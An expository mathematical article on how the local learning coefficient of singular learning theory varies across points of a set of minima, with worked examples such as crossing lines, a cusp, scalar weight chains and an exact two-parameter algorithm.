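# How the local learning coefficient varies across the points of a singular set of minima

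## What does the local learning coefficient measure at one point of a set of minima?

The local learning coefficient measures how much room there is, near one setting of a model's parameters, to change those parameters while keeping the error close to its minimum. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe established for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, with neural networks the best-known example. Watanabe's original learning coefficient, from 2001, describes a whole model. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) attached the same kind of number to a single point. Two parameter settings of one network can therefore have different coefficients, even when both compute the same function.

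### Excess loss and the zero-loss set

A model with d real parameters, collected in a vector w, assigns a probability p(y|x, w) to each output y for an input x. The population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y|x, w) over the true distribution of the data. Mean squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses in machine learning, both have this form. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the same average over n observed examples. Because the training loss varies from sample to sample, any count of "good" parameters based on it would vary too. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) therefore defines the local learning coefficient using the population loss.

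The excess loss K(w) is the population loss minus its minimum. If some parameter reproduces the true distribution, K(w) equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth to the model, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they agree. The zero-loss set W₀ is the set of parameters where K(w) = 0.

In a regular model, W₀ is a single point. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, call a model regular if exactly one parameter minimises the divergence, that parameter lies in the interior of the parameter space, and the Fisher information matrix there is invertible. When the model can reproduce the truth, this matrix holds the second derivatives of K at the minimum, so invertibility means that K curves upwards in every direction. A model that fails any of the three conditions is singular.

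The model "y = cx plus Gaussian noise" has one slope c, and only one value of c fits the truth. If the slope is instead written as a product, "y = abx plus noise", and the true slope is 1, then the excess loss is proportional to (ab − 1)², and W₀ is the whole curve ab = 1. Every point on the curve, such as (1, 1) or (2, ½), gives the same predictions. This curve is smooth, but Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026) observe in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* that the zero-loss set of a singular model can also have singularities, and that K can grow at different rates in different directions.

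### The volume law

Choose a point w* of W₀ and a small closed ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball in which K(w) < ε. As the tolerance ε shrinks to zero, this volume follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c > 0, a positive rational number λ and a positive whole number m. The exponent λ = λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient, and m = m(w*) is its multiplicity. Algebraic geometers know λ as the real log canonical threshold of K at w*. The ball has to be small, because a large one might take in some other minimum around which the volume shrinks more slowly, and the exponent would then belong to that other point.

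For an isolated minimum with positive curvature in all d directions, the volume law follows from the shape of the region K < ε. After a rotation of the axes, K is close to ½(h₁z₁² + … + h_d z_d²), where the z's are distances from w* along the new axes and the h's are the curvatures. The region is then nearly an ellipsoid with half-axes of length √(2ε/hᵢ). Its volume is proportional to the product of these lengths, and therefore to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures affect only the constant c, through the factor 1/√(h₁…h_d). Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, write this factor using the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and note that the formula fails when the determinant is zero. This happens if any curvature is zero, because one half-axis of the ellipsoid then becomes infinite and the quadratic approximation no longer determines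 the volume.

Lau and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two losses in the plane. For w₁² + w₂², the exponent at the origin is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the area. For w₁²w₂⁴, the exponent is ¼, so halving the tolerance leaves about 84% of the area, and the tolerance has to fall sixteenfold before the area halves. The exponent can also be interpreted in terms of information. Specifying the low-loss region within the ball takes −log₂(V(ε)/V(ball)) bits, and when m = 1 each further halving of a small ε adds λ bits. Each halving adds half a bit per parameter for a regular model and usually less for a singular one.

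A point is more degenerate than another if it has a smaller λ or, at equal λ, a larger m. More volume then remains around it as ε goes to zero, but at a particular ε it can have less, because the law doesn't determine c. For example, on a line, K = 10⁸x⁴ has λ = ¼ and K = x² has λ = ½. The quartic is more degenerate, but its low-loss interval is shorter until ε drops below 10⁻⁸. The logarithmic factor also grows slowly. At ε = 10⁻⁶, raising m from 1 to 2 multiplies the volume by only about 14, ignoring constants.

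### The same numbers from a zeta function

Volumes are easy to picture but awkward to compute. Most proofs use an equivalent definition, the zeta function of K at w*:

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z dw, with the integral over the small ball.

The integral converges when z has positive real part, and it extends to the rest of the complex plane except at isolated points called poles. Near a pole z₀, it grows like 1/(z − z₀)^k, where the whole number k is the order of the pole. All the poles are negative rational numbers. The largest is −λ, and its order is m. Some authors, including Ferry and colleagues, use K^(−z) in the integral instead, which flips the signs of the poles, so λ is the smallest pole.

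The two definitions agree because grouping the points of the ball by their excess loss t turns the zeta function into ∫ t^z V′(t) dt, where V′(t) is the rate at which volume grows as the tolerance passes t. If V(t) = c·t^λ, the integral from 0 to 1 is cλ/(z + λ), which has a pole of order 1 at z = −λ. Each additional power of −log t in the volume raises the order of the pole by one.

The zeta function is easy to handle when K is a product of powers of the coordinates, and K can always be brought close enough to this form by resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Near w* there are new coordinates u in which K is a nonvanishing factor times u₁^(2k₁)…u_d^(2k_d), and the change of variables multiplies volumes by a nonvanishing factor times |u₁|^h₁…|u_d|^h_d. Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it.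 Covering the neighborhood of w* generally takes several overlapping sets of coordinates, in which case λ is the smallest value from any set, and m is the largest value among the sets that attain that λ. For x² + y², substituting x = u and y = uv gives K = u²(1 + v²) and a volume factor |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with d/2 for d = 2. Since every ratio is a fraction of whole numbers, λ is rational.

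### Rules for calculating λ and m

Finding a resolution is laborious, but a few rules often make it unnecessary. Lin (2010) proved most of these rules in the form that later papers use, in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*.

We can replace K by any function G that is within constant factors of it near w*, meaning c₁G ≤ K ≤ c₂G for some positive c₁ and c₂. The region K < ε then lies between the regions G < ε/c₂ and G < ε/c₁, so the volumes differ by at most a constant factor and the exponents are the same. For example, x²(1 + y²) has the same λ and m near the origin as x². This replacement is especially useful in statistics because the Kullback–Leibler divergence contains logarithms. Lin showed that if a model has finitely many outcomes, each with positive true probability, the divergence is locally within constant factors of the sum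 of squared errors in the outcome probabilities, which is often a polynomial.

A smooth and smoothly invertible change of coordinates also leaves λ and m unchanged, since it too changes volumes by at most a constant factor. Lau and colleagues stress this property because measures of flatness based on the Hessian lack it. Rescaling a network's weights can change those measures even when the function stays the same. We can use the property to find λ and m for y = abx near (1, 1). If we take u = ab − 1 and a as coordinates there, K is proportional to u² and does not depend on a.

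A single power x^(2k) has λ = 1/(2k) and m = 1, because x^(2k) < ε holds on an interval of length 2ε^(1/(2k)). For example, λ is ½ for x² and ¼ for x⁴. A coordinate on which K does not depend adds nothing to λ. The model y = abx therefore has λ = ½ and m = 1 at (1, 1), whereas a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

When K is a sum of two terms in separate variables, both zero at w*, λ is the sum of their coefficients and m is the sum of their multiplicities minus one. So x² + y⁴ has λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾ and m = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. When K is a product of two factors in separate variables, both zero at w*, its zeta function is the product of their zeta functions. The largest pole of each zeta function is at minus its coefficient, so K has the smaller of the two coefficients, with that factor's multiplicity. If the coefficients are equal, the multiplicities add. So w₁²w₂⁴ has λ = ¼ and m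 = 1, while a²b² has λ = ½ and m = 2.

Lin's paper takes its title from a rule about ideals. Suppose that K is within constant factors of a sum of squares f₁² + … + f_r². The ideal generated by f₁, …, f_r is the set of all sums h₁f₁ + … + h_r f_r, where the h's are analytic functions (functions that equal their power series near each point). If another list of functions generates the same ideal, its sum of squares gives the same λ and m, because the two sums of squares are within constant factors of each other near the point. To see this, write a function g from one list as h₁f₁ + … + h_r f_r, using the functions f from the other. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds g² by (h₁² + … + h_r²)(f₁² + … + f_r²), and the h's are bounded on a small ball. For example, x and x + y² generate the same ideal as x and y², so one can replace K = x² + (x + y²)² by x² + y⁴, which gives λ = ¾.

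Suzuki and colleagues apply these rules to a model from educational testing. The probability that a respondent of ability θ answers item j correctly is a logistic function of aⱼ(θ − bⱼ), where bⱼ is the item's difficulty and aⱼ measures how sharply it discriminates between respondents. With M items, one respondent whose ability is set to zero, and every true probability equal to one half, K is within constant factors of a₁²b₁² + … + a_M²b_M² near the point where all the a's and b's are zero. Each term has λ = ½ and m = 2, so by the sum rule K has λ = M/2 and m = 2M − (M − 1) = M + 1. A regular model with the same number of parameters, 2M, has λ = M and m = 1.

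With two or more respondents, the terms for different items share the respondents' abilities, so the condition about separate variables fails and we cannot simply add the terms' learning coefficients. Suzuki and colleagues had to change coordinates first, and found that λ is still M/2 at the corresponding point but m drops to 1.

### A factor of two between conventions

Papers define the threshold of an ideal in two ways that differ by a factor of two. Lin raises f₁² + … + f_r² to the power −z/2, whereas the definition for K itself uses −z. Lin's threshold is therefore 2λ, and halving it gives the learning coefficient λ. For example, K = x² has coefficient ½, but the ideal generated by x has threshold 1. This is why the volume law in Lin (2012), in *Useful Facts about RLCT*, has the exponent λ/2, where λ denotes Lin's threshold. Ferry and colleagues use the power −z for ideals too, so their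 values need no halving. The multiplicity is the same in both conventions. Below, λ always denotes the learning coefficient, which is d/2 for a regular model with d parameters.

### Posterior weight

The volume law concerns the population loss alone, but its main use is in Bayesian inference. There one starts from a prior density φ(w) on the parameters, and after n examples the posterior density is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nLₙ(w)). Let U be a small neighbourhood of a point of W₀. Watanabe's theory gives its posterior weight, the integral of this expression over U, for large n: apart from a factor common to all zero-loss points and a random factor of constant order, it scales as

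n^(−λ(U)) · (log n)^(m(U)−1).

Here λ(U) is the smallest coefficient of any zero-loss point in U, and m(U) is the largest multiplicity among the points that attain it. The number of examples corresponds to 1/ε, so a neighbourhood with more volume at small tolerances has more weight in large samples.

Lau and colleagues state the law in terms of the local free energy, which is the negative logarithm of the weight. It equals nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a random term that stays bounded in probability. They assume that no minimum in the neighbourhood is more degenerate than w*, and that all the best parameters give the same distribution, which makes nLₙ the same at each of them. The second assumption holds automatically when the model can reproduce the true distribution, but they concede that it is unclear how reasonable their assumptions are for networks trained on real data.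 In a regular model, the λ log n term is (d/2) log n, the penalty for parameters in the Bayesian information criterion. Methods for estimating λ by sampling are based on the same expansion.

At an interior point with a smooth positive prior, λ and m depend only on K. The prior density lies between two positive constants near w*, so it changes the weight by at most a constant factor and does not appear in the scaling law. A prior that vanishes at the point can change λ. With K = x² on a line and a prior proportional to |x| near zero, the formula for powers of coordinates gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, whereas a positive prior gives ½. An edge of the parameter space can also change λ. Lin computed the threshold of xy² at the corner of two wedges and found ⅔ on the wedge 0 ≤ x ≤ y but ½ on the wedge 0 ≤ y ≤ x.

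## What happens where lines of minima cross?

When the true slope is zero, the model y = w₁w₂x plus Gaussian noise has excess loss proportional to K = (w₁w₂)². K is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the set of minima consists of the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. Every point on these axes gives the same predictions.

### The area around a cross

Near any point on the w₁-axis other than the origin, w₁² lies between two positive constants, so K is within constant factors of w₂², which gives λ = ½ and m = 1. The same holds on the w₂-axis with the roles of w₁ and w₂ swapped. At the origin, where the axes cross, K has the form a²b² from the previous section, so λ is still ½ but m rises to 2.

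The areas can be calculated exactly. Write t = √ε, so that K < ε means |w₁w₂| < t, and let both weights range from −1 to 1. In the quadrant where both are positive, any w₁ below t allows every w₂ up to 1, which contributes an area of t. For w₁ between t and 1, w₂ has to stay below t/w₁, and the integral of t/w₁ from t to 1 is t·log(1/t). The four quadrants together have the area

V(ε) = 4t(1 + log(1/t)) = 2√ε·log(1/ε) + 4√ε.

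This is the volume law with λ = ½ and m = 2. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the area is about 0.224.

The strip of the square where w₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 contains part of an axis but not the origin. Its low-loss area is the integral of 2t/w₁ from 0.5 to 1, which is 2t·log 2, or about 0.014 at the same ε. The strip is a quarter of the size of the square, and per unit area the square has about four times as much low-loss area. This ratio grows slowly as ε shrinks, reaching about 7 at ε = 10⁻⁸.

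The logarithm appears because the crossing has the same shape at every scale. The strip with w₁ between 0.25 and 0.5 is half as wide as the one between 0.5 and 1, but its low-loss values of w₂ extend twice as far, so both strips have a low-loss area of 2t·log 2. Each further halving of w₁ adds the same area until, after log₂(1/t) halvings, w₁ falls to about t and the low-loss values of w₂ reach the edge of the square.

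Shrinking the square around the origin does not remove the logarithm. If the weights range from −r to r, the low-loss area is 4t(1 + log(r²/t)) for t below r², and its leading term, 4t·log(1/t), does not depend on r. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the square with r = 0.1 covers 1% of the original square but contains 55% of its low-loss area. As the sample grows, Bayesian posterior mass moves towards the origin in the same slow way.

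### Unequal powers

λ itself differs between points only if K is flatter at some of them. The loss w₁²w₂⁴, which Lau and colleagues used as an illustration, has the same zero-loss set as the cross. Where only w₁ is zero, K is within constant factors of w₁², so λ = ½. Where only w₂ is zero, K is within constant factors of w₂⁴, so λ = ¼. The origin has the values from the previous section, λ = ¼ and m = 1. So λ drops from ½ to ¼ at the crossing along the line w₁ = 0, while neither λ nor m changes along the line w₂ = 0.

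This loss occurs in a very small neural network. In *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, Graziani (2026) considers a single hidden unit with a power activation and output b(ax)^r, where the true function is zero. The smallest λ on the zero-loss set is 1/(2r), with m = 1. For r = 2, the loss is proportional to b²a⁴. The output depends on the incoming weight a only through a², so moving a slightly away from zero changes the output very little. If the true function is instead b(ax)^r with a and b both nonzero, λ is ½.

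### Several lines through one point, and how a blow-up works

Now take k distinct lines through the origin of the plane, and let K be the square of the product of their equations. With three or more lines, the factors share variables in every choice of coordinates, so the product rule does not apply. The usual tool is then the blow-up, a change of coordinates that replaces a point with all the directions through it.

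In the plane, the change of coordinates is x = u and y = uv, as in the previous section's calculation for x² + y². Here v is the slope of the line from the origin to (x, y), and u measures the position along that line. Every point with u = 0 corresponds to the origin, but each has its own slope v. Two lines that cross at the origin have different slopes, so they no longer meet in the new coordinates. The vertical direction has no finite slope, so a second set of coordinates, x = uv and y = u, covers it.

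The equation of a line, ax + by = 0, turns into u(a + bv) = 0. Each of the k equations contributes one factor u, so K becomes u^(2k) times the squares of the k brackets. The substitution also multiplies areas by |u|. The ratio rule for products of powers then gives (1 + 1)/(2k) = 1/k for the coordinate u. At the slope of one of the lines, a single bracket vanishes, and its ratio is ½. The smallest ratio is the learning coefficient:

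λ = min(½, 1/k).

The local learning coefficient is therefore ⅓ where three lines cross and ¼ where four cross, with m = 1 in both cases. For two lines the ratios are equal, so m = 2, as on the cross.

*Classification of Real Hyperplane Singularities by Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Kosta and Windisch, 2024) derives the general formula for lines with exponents. If K is the square of a product in which the lines have exponents s₁, …, s_n, then λ is the smaller of 1/(2s), where s is the largest exponent, and 1/(s₁ + … + s_n). (The paper states thresholds for the product itself, which are twice as large.) For w₁²w₂⁴, the exponents are 1 and 2, so λ is ¼, the smaller of ¼ and ⅓.

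The result also covers planes and hyperplanes in any number of dimensions. Each intersection of hyperplanes gives a quotient, which is its codimension (the number of parameters minus its dimension) divided by the total exponent of the hyperplanes that contain it. For the squared product, λ is half the smallest quotient. The three coordinate planes in space all meet only at the origin, where the quotient is 3/3, so λ stays at ½. If three planes share a whole line, the quotient there is ⅔, so λ falls to ⅓. When all the exponents are 1, a crossing lowers λ only if the number of hyperplanes through an intersection exceeds its codimension.

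The shape of the zero-loss set does not determine λ. The loss K = x²(x² + y²)² is zero only on the line x = 0, which has no crossing or corner. But the substitution x = uv, y = u turns K into u⁶v²(1 + v²)², so λ = 2/6 = ⅓ at the origin and ½ elsewhere on the line. Over the complex numbers, the equation x² + y² = 0 defines two more lines, which meet the real plane only at the origin but flatten K there as much as two real lines would.

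### The cusp

A single curve can also have an exceptional point. The curve y² = x³ has a sharp tip, called a cusp, at the origin. Benito, Faber and Smith (2013), in *Measuring Singularities with Frobenius*, compare it with the crossing xy = 0. Both polynomials have a lowest term of degree two, so that degree can't show that the cusp is more singular, but the learning coefficient differs between them.

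Let K = (y² − x³)², which is zero on a curve with its tip at the origin. Away from the tip, the gradient of y² − x³ is nonzero on the curve, so we can use this function as a local coordinate. K is the square of that coordinate, so λ = ½ with m = 1. Near the tip, K is less than 4ε when |x| < ε^(1/6) and |y| < ε^(1/4). The area of this rectangle is proportional to ε^(1/6 + 1/4) = ε^(5/12), so λ at the tip is at most 5/12.

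Blow-ups show that the coefficient is exactly 5/12. The substitution x = u, y = uv gives K = u⁴(v² − u)². The curve v² = u is smooth but tangent to the line u = 0, so K is not yet a product of powers of coordinates. A second blow-up at the point of contact leaves three lines through one point, and a third blow-up separates them. The three blow-ups contribute the ratios 2/4, 3/6 and 5/12, and the curve itself contributes ½. The smallest is 5/12, and only one coordinate attains it, so m = 1. The gap between ½ and 5/12 has little effect in practice. Ignoring constants, it changes the volume by only a factor of ten even at ε = 10⁻¹².

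### One hidden unit with two inputs

The lines and curves above are all one-dimensional. In larger models the zero-loss set can have components, the irreducible pieces that make it up, of different dimensions. Take a linear network with two inputs and one hidden unit, whose output is b(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂), and let the true output be zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the excess loss is proportional to

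K = b²(a₁² + a₂²).

The zero-loss set consists of the plane b = 0, where the outgoing weight is zero, and the line a₁ = a₂ = 0, where both incoming weights are zero. Away from the origin, K is within constant factors of b² near points on the plane, so λ = ½ there, and within constant factors of a₁² + a₂² near points on the line, so λ = 1 there. At the origin, where the plane and line cross, the product rule gives the smaller value, λ = ½, with m = 1.

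Along the line, λ therefore drops from 1 to ½ at the origin. Along the plane, λ and the multiplicity both stay the same at the origin, even though the two components cross there. This follows from the volume calculation. When the incoming weights are at distance ρ from zero, b can range over an interval of length 2t/ρ. With one input, integrating this length over the incoming weight gives the logarithm found above. With two inputs, the incoming weights at distance about ρ fill a ring whose area is proportional to ρ, which cancels the 1/ρ and leaves no logarithm.

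In the region where ρ and |b| are at most 1, the low-loss volume is 4πt − 2πt², which has no logarithm. At ε = 10⁻⁴ it is about 0.125. The part with b between 0.5 and 1, which surrounds a piece of the line, has a low-loss volume of πt², or about 0.0003. The ratio is about 400, compared with 16 for the square and strip around the cross. It is larger here because the exponents differ.

The same loss is the smallest case of a model that represents a matrix as a product of two thinner ones. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, Wang and Yang (2026) apply blow-ups to a model of this kind that fills in a matrix's missing entries, and find several regimes with different learning coefficients.

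### A chain of scalar weights

Adding layers to the first model gives the chain y = w₁w₂…w_L x plus noise. If the true slope is zero, K = (w₁w₂…w_L)², and at least one weight is zero at every zero-loss point. Near a point where exactly k weights are zero, the squares of the other weights lie between positive constants, so K is within constant factors of the product of the squares of those k weights. By the product rule, the point has λ = ½ and m = k.

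Depth therefore does not change λ in this model, but it allows larger multiplicities. In the cube where the k weights range from −1 to 1 and the others are 1, the fraction of the volume with K < ε is

t·(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2! + … + ℓ^(k−1)/(k−1)!), where ℓ = log(1/t).

At ε = 10⁻⁴, this fraction is 1% at the point with one zero weight, 5.6% with two, 16% with three and 32% with four, even though all four points have the same λ.

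The result depends on the weights being free to vary separately. If all L layers share one weight w, then K = w^(2L) and λ = 1/(2L), which falls with depth.

| Excess loss K | Zero-loss point | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁w₂)² | On one axis | 1/2 | 1 |
| | Origin | 1/2 | 2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | w₁ = 0, w₂ ≠ 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | w₂ = 0, w₁ ≠ 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| | Origin | 1/4 | 1 |
| Squared product of k ≥ 3 lines | On one line only | 1/2 | 1 |
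| | Common point | 1/k | 1 |
| x²(x² + y²)² | x = 0, y ≠ 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| | Origin | 1/3 | 1 |
| (y² − x³)² | On the curve, away from the tip | 1/2 | 1 |
| | Tip | 5/12 | 1 |
| b²(a₁² + a₂²) | b = 0, incoming weights not both zero | 1/2 | 1 |
| | a₁ = a₂ = 0, b ≠ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | Origin | 1/2 | 1 |
| (w₁…w_L)² | Exactly k weights zero | 1/2 | k |

### An exact algorithm for two parameters

Choosing blow-ups by hand becomes impractical for polynomials with many terms. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, present what they believe is the first algorithm that computes λ exactly for any polynomial in two variables. It takes a polynomial with rational coefficients and returns λ at the origin.

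The algorithm uses the Newton polygon of K. Each term x^α y^β of K gives a point (α, β), and the polygon is the convex hull of the quadrants above and to the right of these points. If the diagonal α = β meets the polygon's boundary at (δ, δ), the candidate for λ is 1/δ. For the cusp, the terms y⁴, x³y² and x⁶ lie on one edge, which the diagonal meets at δ = 12/5. This gives 5/12 without any blow-up.

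The candidate can be wrong if the coordinates are badly chosen. For K = (y − x²)², whose zero-loss set is a smooth parabola, the polygon gives ¾, but λ is ½. The terms along the polygon's edge cancel on the parabola, but the polygon does not reflect this because it does not depend on the coefficients. The algorithm therefore forms a one-variable polynomial from the coefficients on each edge and checks that no root has a multiplicity above δ. Here the polynomial has a double root and δ is 4/3, so the check fails. Substituting y + x² for y turns K into y², for which δ = 2 and λ = ½.

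Alexander Varchenko introduced this method in 1976, but the substitutions can go on forever. For K = ((1 + x)y − x)², the zero-loss curve is y = x/(1 + x) = x − x² + x³ − …, and each substitution removes one term of the series. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved that the algorithm needs fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x steps, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of K in x and y. If the check still fails after those steps, λ is one divided by the largest multiplicity of a root, so λ = ½ in this example.

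The algorithm does not return m. On the cross (w₁w₂)², it gives ½ both at the origin and elsewhere on the axes, so it does not distinguish these points, which differ only in m.

To test it, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used networks with the activation x^r in which all L layers share one 2×2 weight matrix. The matrix depends on two parameters, with θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₂² on the diagonal and θ₁² in the other two positions. The true function is zero, and they computed λ at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. For r = 2, the values for one to five layers are 3/4, 1/4, 3/28, 1/20 and 3/124. All twelve values that they obtained, for r between 2 and 4, agree with the formula

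λ = 3(r − 1) / (4(r^L − 1)).

The rules for combining losses explain this pattern. With u = θ₁ + θ₂, the one-layer loss is within constant factors of u² + θ₁⁴, so λ = ½ + ¼ = ¾. With L layers, the output has degree D = 1 + r + … + r^(L−1) in the entries of the matrix. The output does not vanish identically for any direction from which the matrix can approach zero, so K is within constant factors of the one-layer loss raised to the power D. Raising a loss to the power D divides λ by D, which gives the formula. These networks have no other zero-loss point near the origin, so λ falls with depth without any lines crossing. The shared weights cause this fall, as in the chain with one repeated weight.

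The exact values also provide a check on estimates from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds noise to minibatch gradient steps. The estimates were too low in all twelve cases. For r = 2, the error grew from 9.7% with one layer to 75.2% with five. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout, and SGLD estimates are sensitive to these settings, so better tuning might reduce the errors. Neither method produced a value for the three largest networks, because the exact computation did not finish within an hour and the sampler became numerically unstable.

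Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for three or more parameters that avoids a full resolution of singularities. An upper bound is easier to obtain, and *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) derives one for any number of parameters by linear programming on the exponents of K. This amounts to finding the best rectangular box of the kind used above for the cusp. The bound is exact for the cusp, but for (y − x²)² it is ¾, which is too high because this method also ignores the coefficients.

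## What rules govern the change from point to point, and when is the value half the codimension?

In every example so far, λ at a special point is no higher than λ at nearby zero-loss points. This holds whenever K is analytic, and it follows from the volume law.

### Why λ can only stay the same or drop

Every zero-loss point w* has a ball around it small enough for the volume law to hold with exponent λ(w*). Any other zero-loss point w in this ball is the center of a smaller ball, inside the first, where the law holds with exponent λ(w). At every tolerance, the larger ball contains at least as much low-loss volume as the smaller one, so its low-loss volume can't shrink faster as the tolerance goes to zero. Therefore λ(w*) ≤ λ(w) and, if the two are equal, m(w*) ≥ m(w). If a sequence of zero-loss points converges to w*, λ can drop at the limit but can't rise, which means that λ is lower semicontinuous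 on the zero-loss set.

For the free energy expansion, Lau and colleagues assume, among other things, that no minimum in the neighbourhood is more degenerate than w*. The same argument shows that this always holds in a small enough neighbourhood of a zero-loss point, although it may not hold in one of fixed size.

The corresponding semicontinuity theorem for complex log canonical thresholds is harder when the function changes along with the point. Mustață's *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds* (2011) call semicontinuity "a deeper property". *Variation of log canonical thresholds in linear systems* (2014) proves it for families of varieties, where the threshold also takes only finitely many values.

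### One ratio for each divisor

Resolution of singularities also shows where the drops occur. It turns K into a product of powers uⱼ^(2kⱼ) and rescales volumes by powers |uⱼ|^hⱼ. Each equation uⱼ = 0 with kⱼ > 0 describes a hypersurface, called a divisor, on which K is zero. Some divisors are copies of hypersurfaces already in W₀, while blow-ups create others, called exceptional divisors. The exponents h and k are constant along a divisor, so each divisor has a single ratio (h + 1)/(2k).

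The change of coordinates maps each divisor onto a closed part of W₀. At a zero-loss point w, λ(w) is the smallest ratio among the divisors whose image contains w. The multiplicity m(w) is the largest number of divisors with this ratio that meet at one point that maps to w.

The zero set of K = b²(a₁² + a₂²) is a plane and a line that cross at the origin. Substituting a₁ = u, a₂ = uv gives K = b²u²(1 + v²) and a volume factor |u|. The divisor b = 0 has ratio ½ and maps onto the plane, while u = 0 has ratio (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and maps onto the line. At points of the line away from the origin, only u = 0 contributes, so λ = 1. Both divisors lie over the origin, so λ there is the smaller ratio, ½. At the cusp, the divisor with ratio 5/12 maps onto the tip alone, so it lowers λ only there.

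Lin shows that a compact part of W₀ needs only finitely many coordinate patches, so it has finitely many divisors and finitely many values of λ. An unbounded set can have infinitely many values. For example, some analytic function on the line has a zero of order 2n at each positive integer n. Its λ at n is 1/(2n), so λ has no smallest value. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the Fibers of the Multiplication Map*, note that λ always attains its minimum when the function is a polynomial.

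Because λ takes finitely many values and is lower semicontinuous, it is constant near every point of W₀ outside a closed subset with no interior in W₀. The constant can differ between components, as it does on the two axes where w₁²w₂⁴ vanishes.

### Finding the smallest value

For a compact parameter space, Lin proved that the learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest local one, with the largest multiplicity among the points that attain it. Finding those points can be difficult. One might look for the points where K is flattest, in the sense that its lowest-degree terms have the highest degree p. This degree does limit λ:

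1/p ≤ λ ≤ d/p.

The upper bound holds because K is at most a constant times the p-th power of the distance from the point, so the region K < ε contains a ball of radius proportional to ε^(1/p). The lower bound uses a direction in which the terms of degree p do not vanish. The p-th derivative of K in that direction stays away from zero near the point, so on every line parallel to it, the part near the point where K < ε has total length at most a constant times ε^(1/p). Mustață's notes include the complex version of the lower bound.

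Lin conjectured a relation between λ and this degree, and inferred from it that the smallest λ must occur at a point of highest degree. That inference fails for K = (x² + y² + z²)²(x − 1)². At the origin the lowest degree is 4 and λ = ¾, but on the plane x = 1 it is 2 and λ = ½.

The true parameter may not have the smallest λ either. Ferry and colleagues studied low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a network by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. They assumed the network's output depends linearly on this product. When some changes to the product are undetectable from the data, the smallest λ can occur at parameters where the rank of BA differs from the true rank.

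### The splitting lemma

Many calculations are easier if we separate out the directions in which K grows quadratically. Suppose that, near a zero-loss point, K is within constant factors of f₁² + … + f_D², where the f's are analytic and zero at the point. Let s be the largest number of f's whose gradients at that point are linearly independent. Then s is also the rank of the Hessian of K, because K and the sum of squares grow quadratically in the same directions. When the model can reproduce the truth, s is also the rank of the Fisher information matrix.

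Ferry and colleagues prove that K is then within constant factors of

x₁² + … + x_s² + χ₁(y)² + χ₂(y)² + …,

where x and y are separate sets of coordinates and the functions χ have no constant or linear terms. The proof has three steps:

1. Choose s of the f's with independent gradients, and use them as the coordinates x. The inverse function theorem allows this.
2. Write each remaining function as f(x, y) = f(0, y) + (a combination of the x's). Subtracting the combination does not change the ideal, so f(0, y) can replace f(x, y).
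3. The functions f(0, y) have no linear terms, since otherwise more than s gradients would be independent.

The sum rule now gives

λ = s/2 + λ_χ and m = m_χ,

where λ_χ and m_χ belong to the residual singularity, the sum of the squares of the χ's. If every χ is identically zero, then λ_χ = 0 and m_χ = 1.

For example, let f₁ = x + z² and f₂ = x + y². Their gradients at the origin are equal, so s = 1. With f₁ as the new coordinate, subtracting it from f₂ leaves y² − z² = (y − z)(y + z). The square of this product is the loss for a pair of crossing lines, which has λ = ½ and m = 2. The f₁² term adds another ½ to λ, so K has λ = 1 and m = 2 at the origin. The lemma also gives λ = ½ for K = (y − x²)², because y − x² is the only function and its gradient is nonzero.

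### Bounds from the Hessian and the codimension

The residual term λ_χ is never negative, so λ is at least half the rank of the Hessian. An upper bound comes from the dimension of W₀. Let c be the codimension of W₀ at w*, taken along the largest piece through w*. Near a generic point of this piece, W₀ is a smooth manifold, and we can choose c coordinates v that are zero on it. K and its first derivatives vanish on the manifold, so K is at most a constant times |v|². The low-loss volume is therefore at least a constant times ε^(c/2), which gives λ ≤ c/2 at the generic point. Such points lie arbitrarily close to w*, so by semicontinuity the bound also holds at w*. Together,

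(rank of the Hessian)/2 ≤ λ ≤ (codimension)/2.

Another upper bound follows from the splitting lemma. The residual has d − s variables, and its lowest terms have degree at least 4 because the χ's start at degree 2. Hence λ_χ ≤ (d − s)/4, and λ ≤ (d + s)/4. In the example with f₁ and f₂, d = 3 and s = 1, so the bound equals the exact value, 1. The bound is most useful when W₀ has small dimension but K is flat in many directions.

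### Morse–Bott points

At a Morse–Bott point, W₀ is a smooth manifold and K grows quadratically in every direction perpendicular to it. The rank of the Hessian then equals the codimension c, so the two bounds coincide and λ = c/2.

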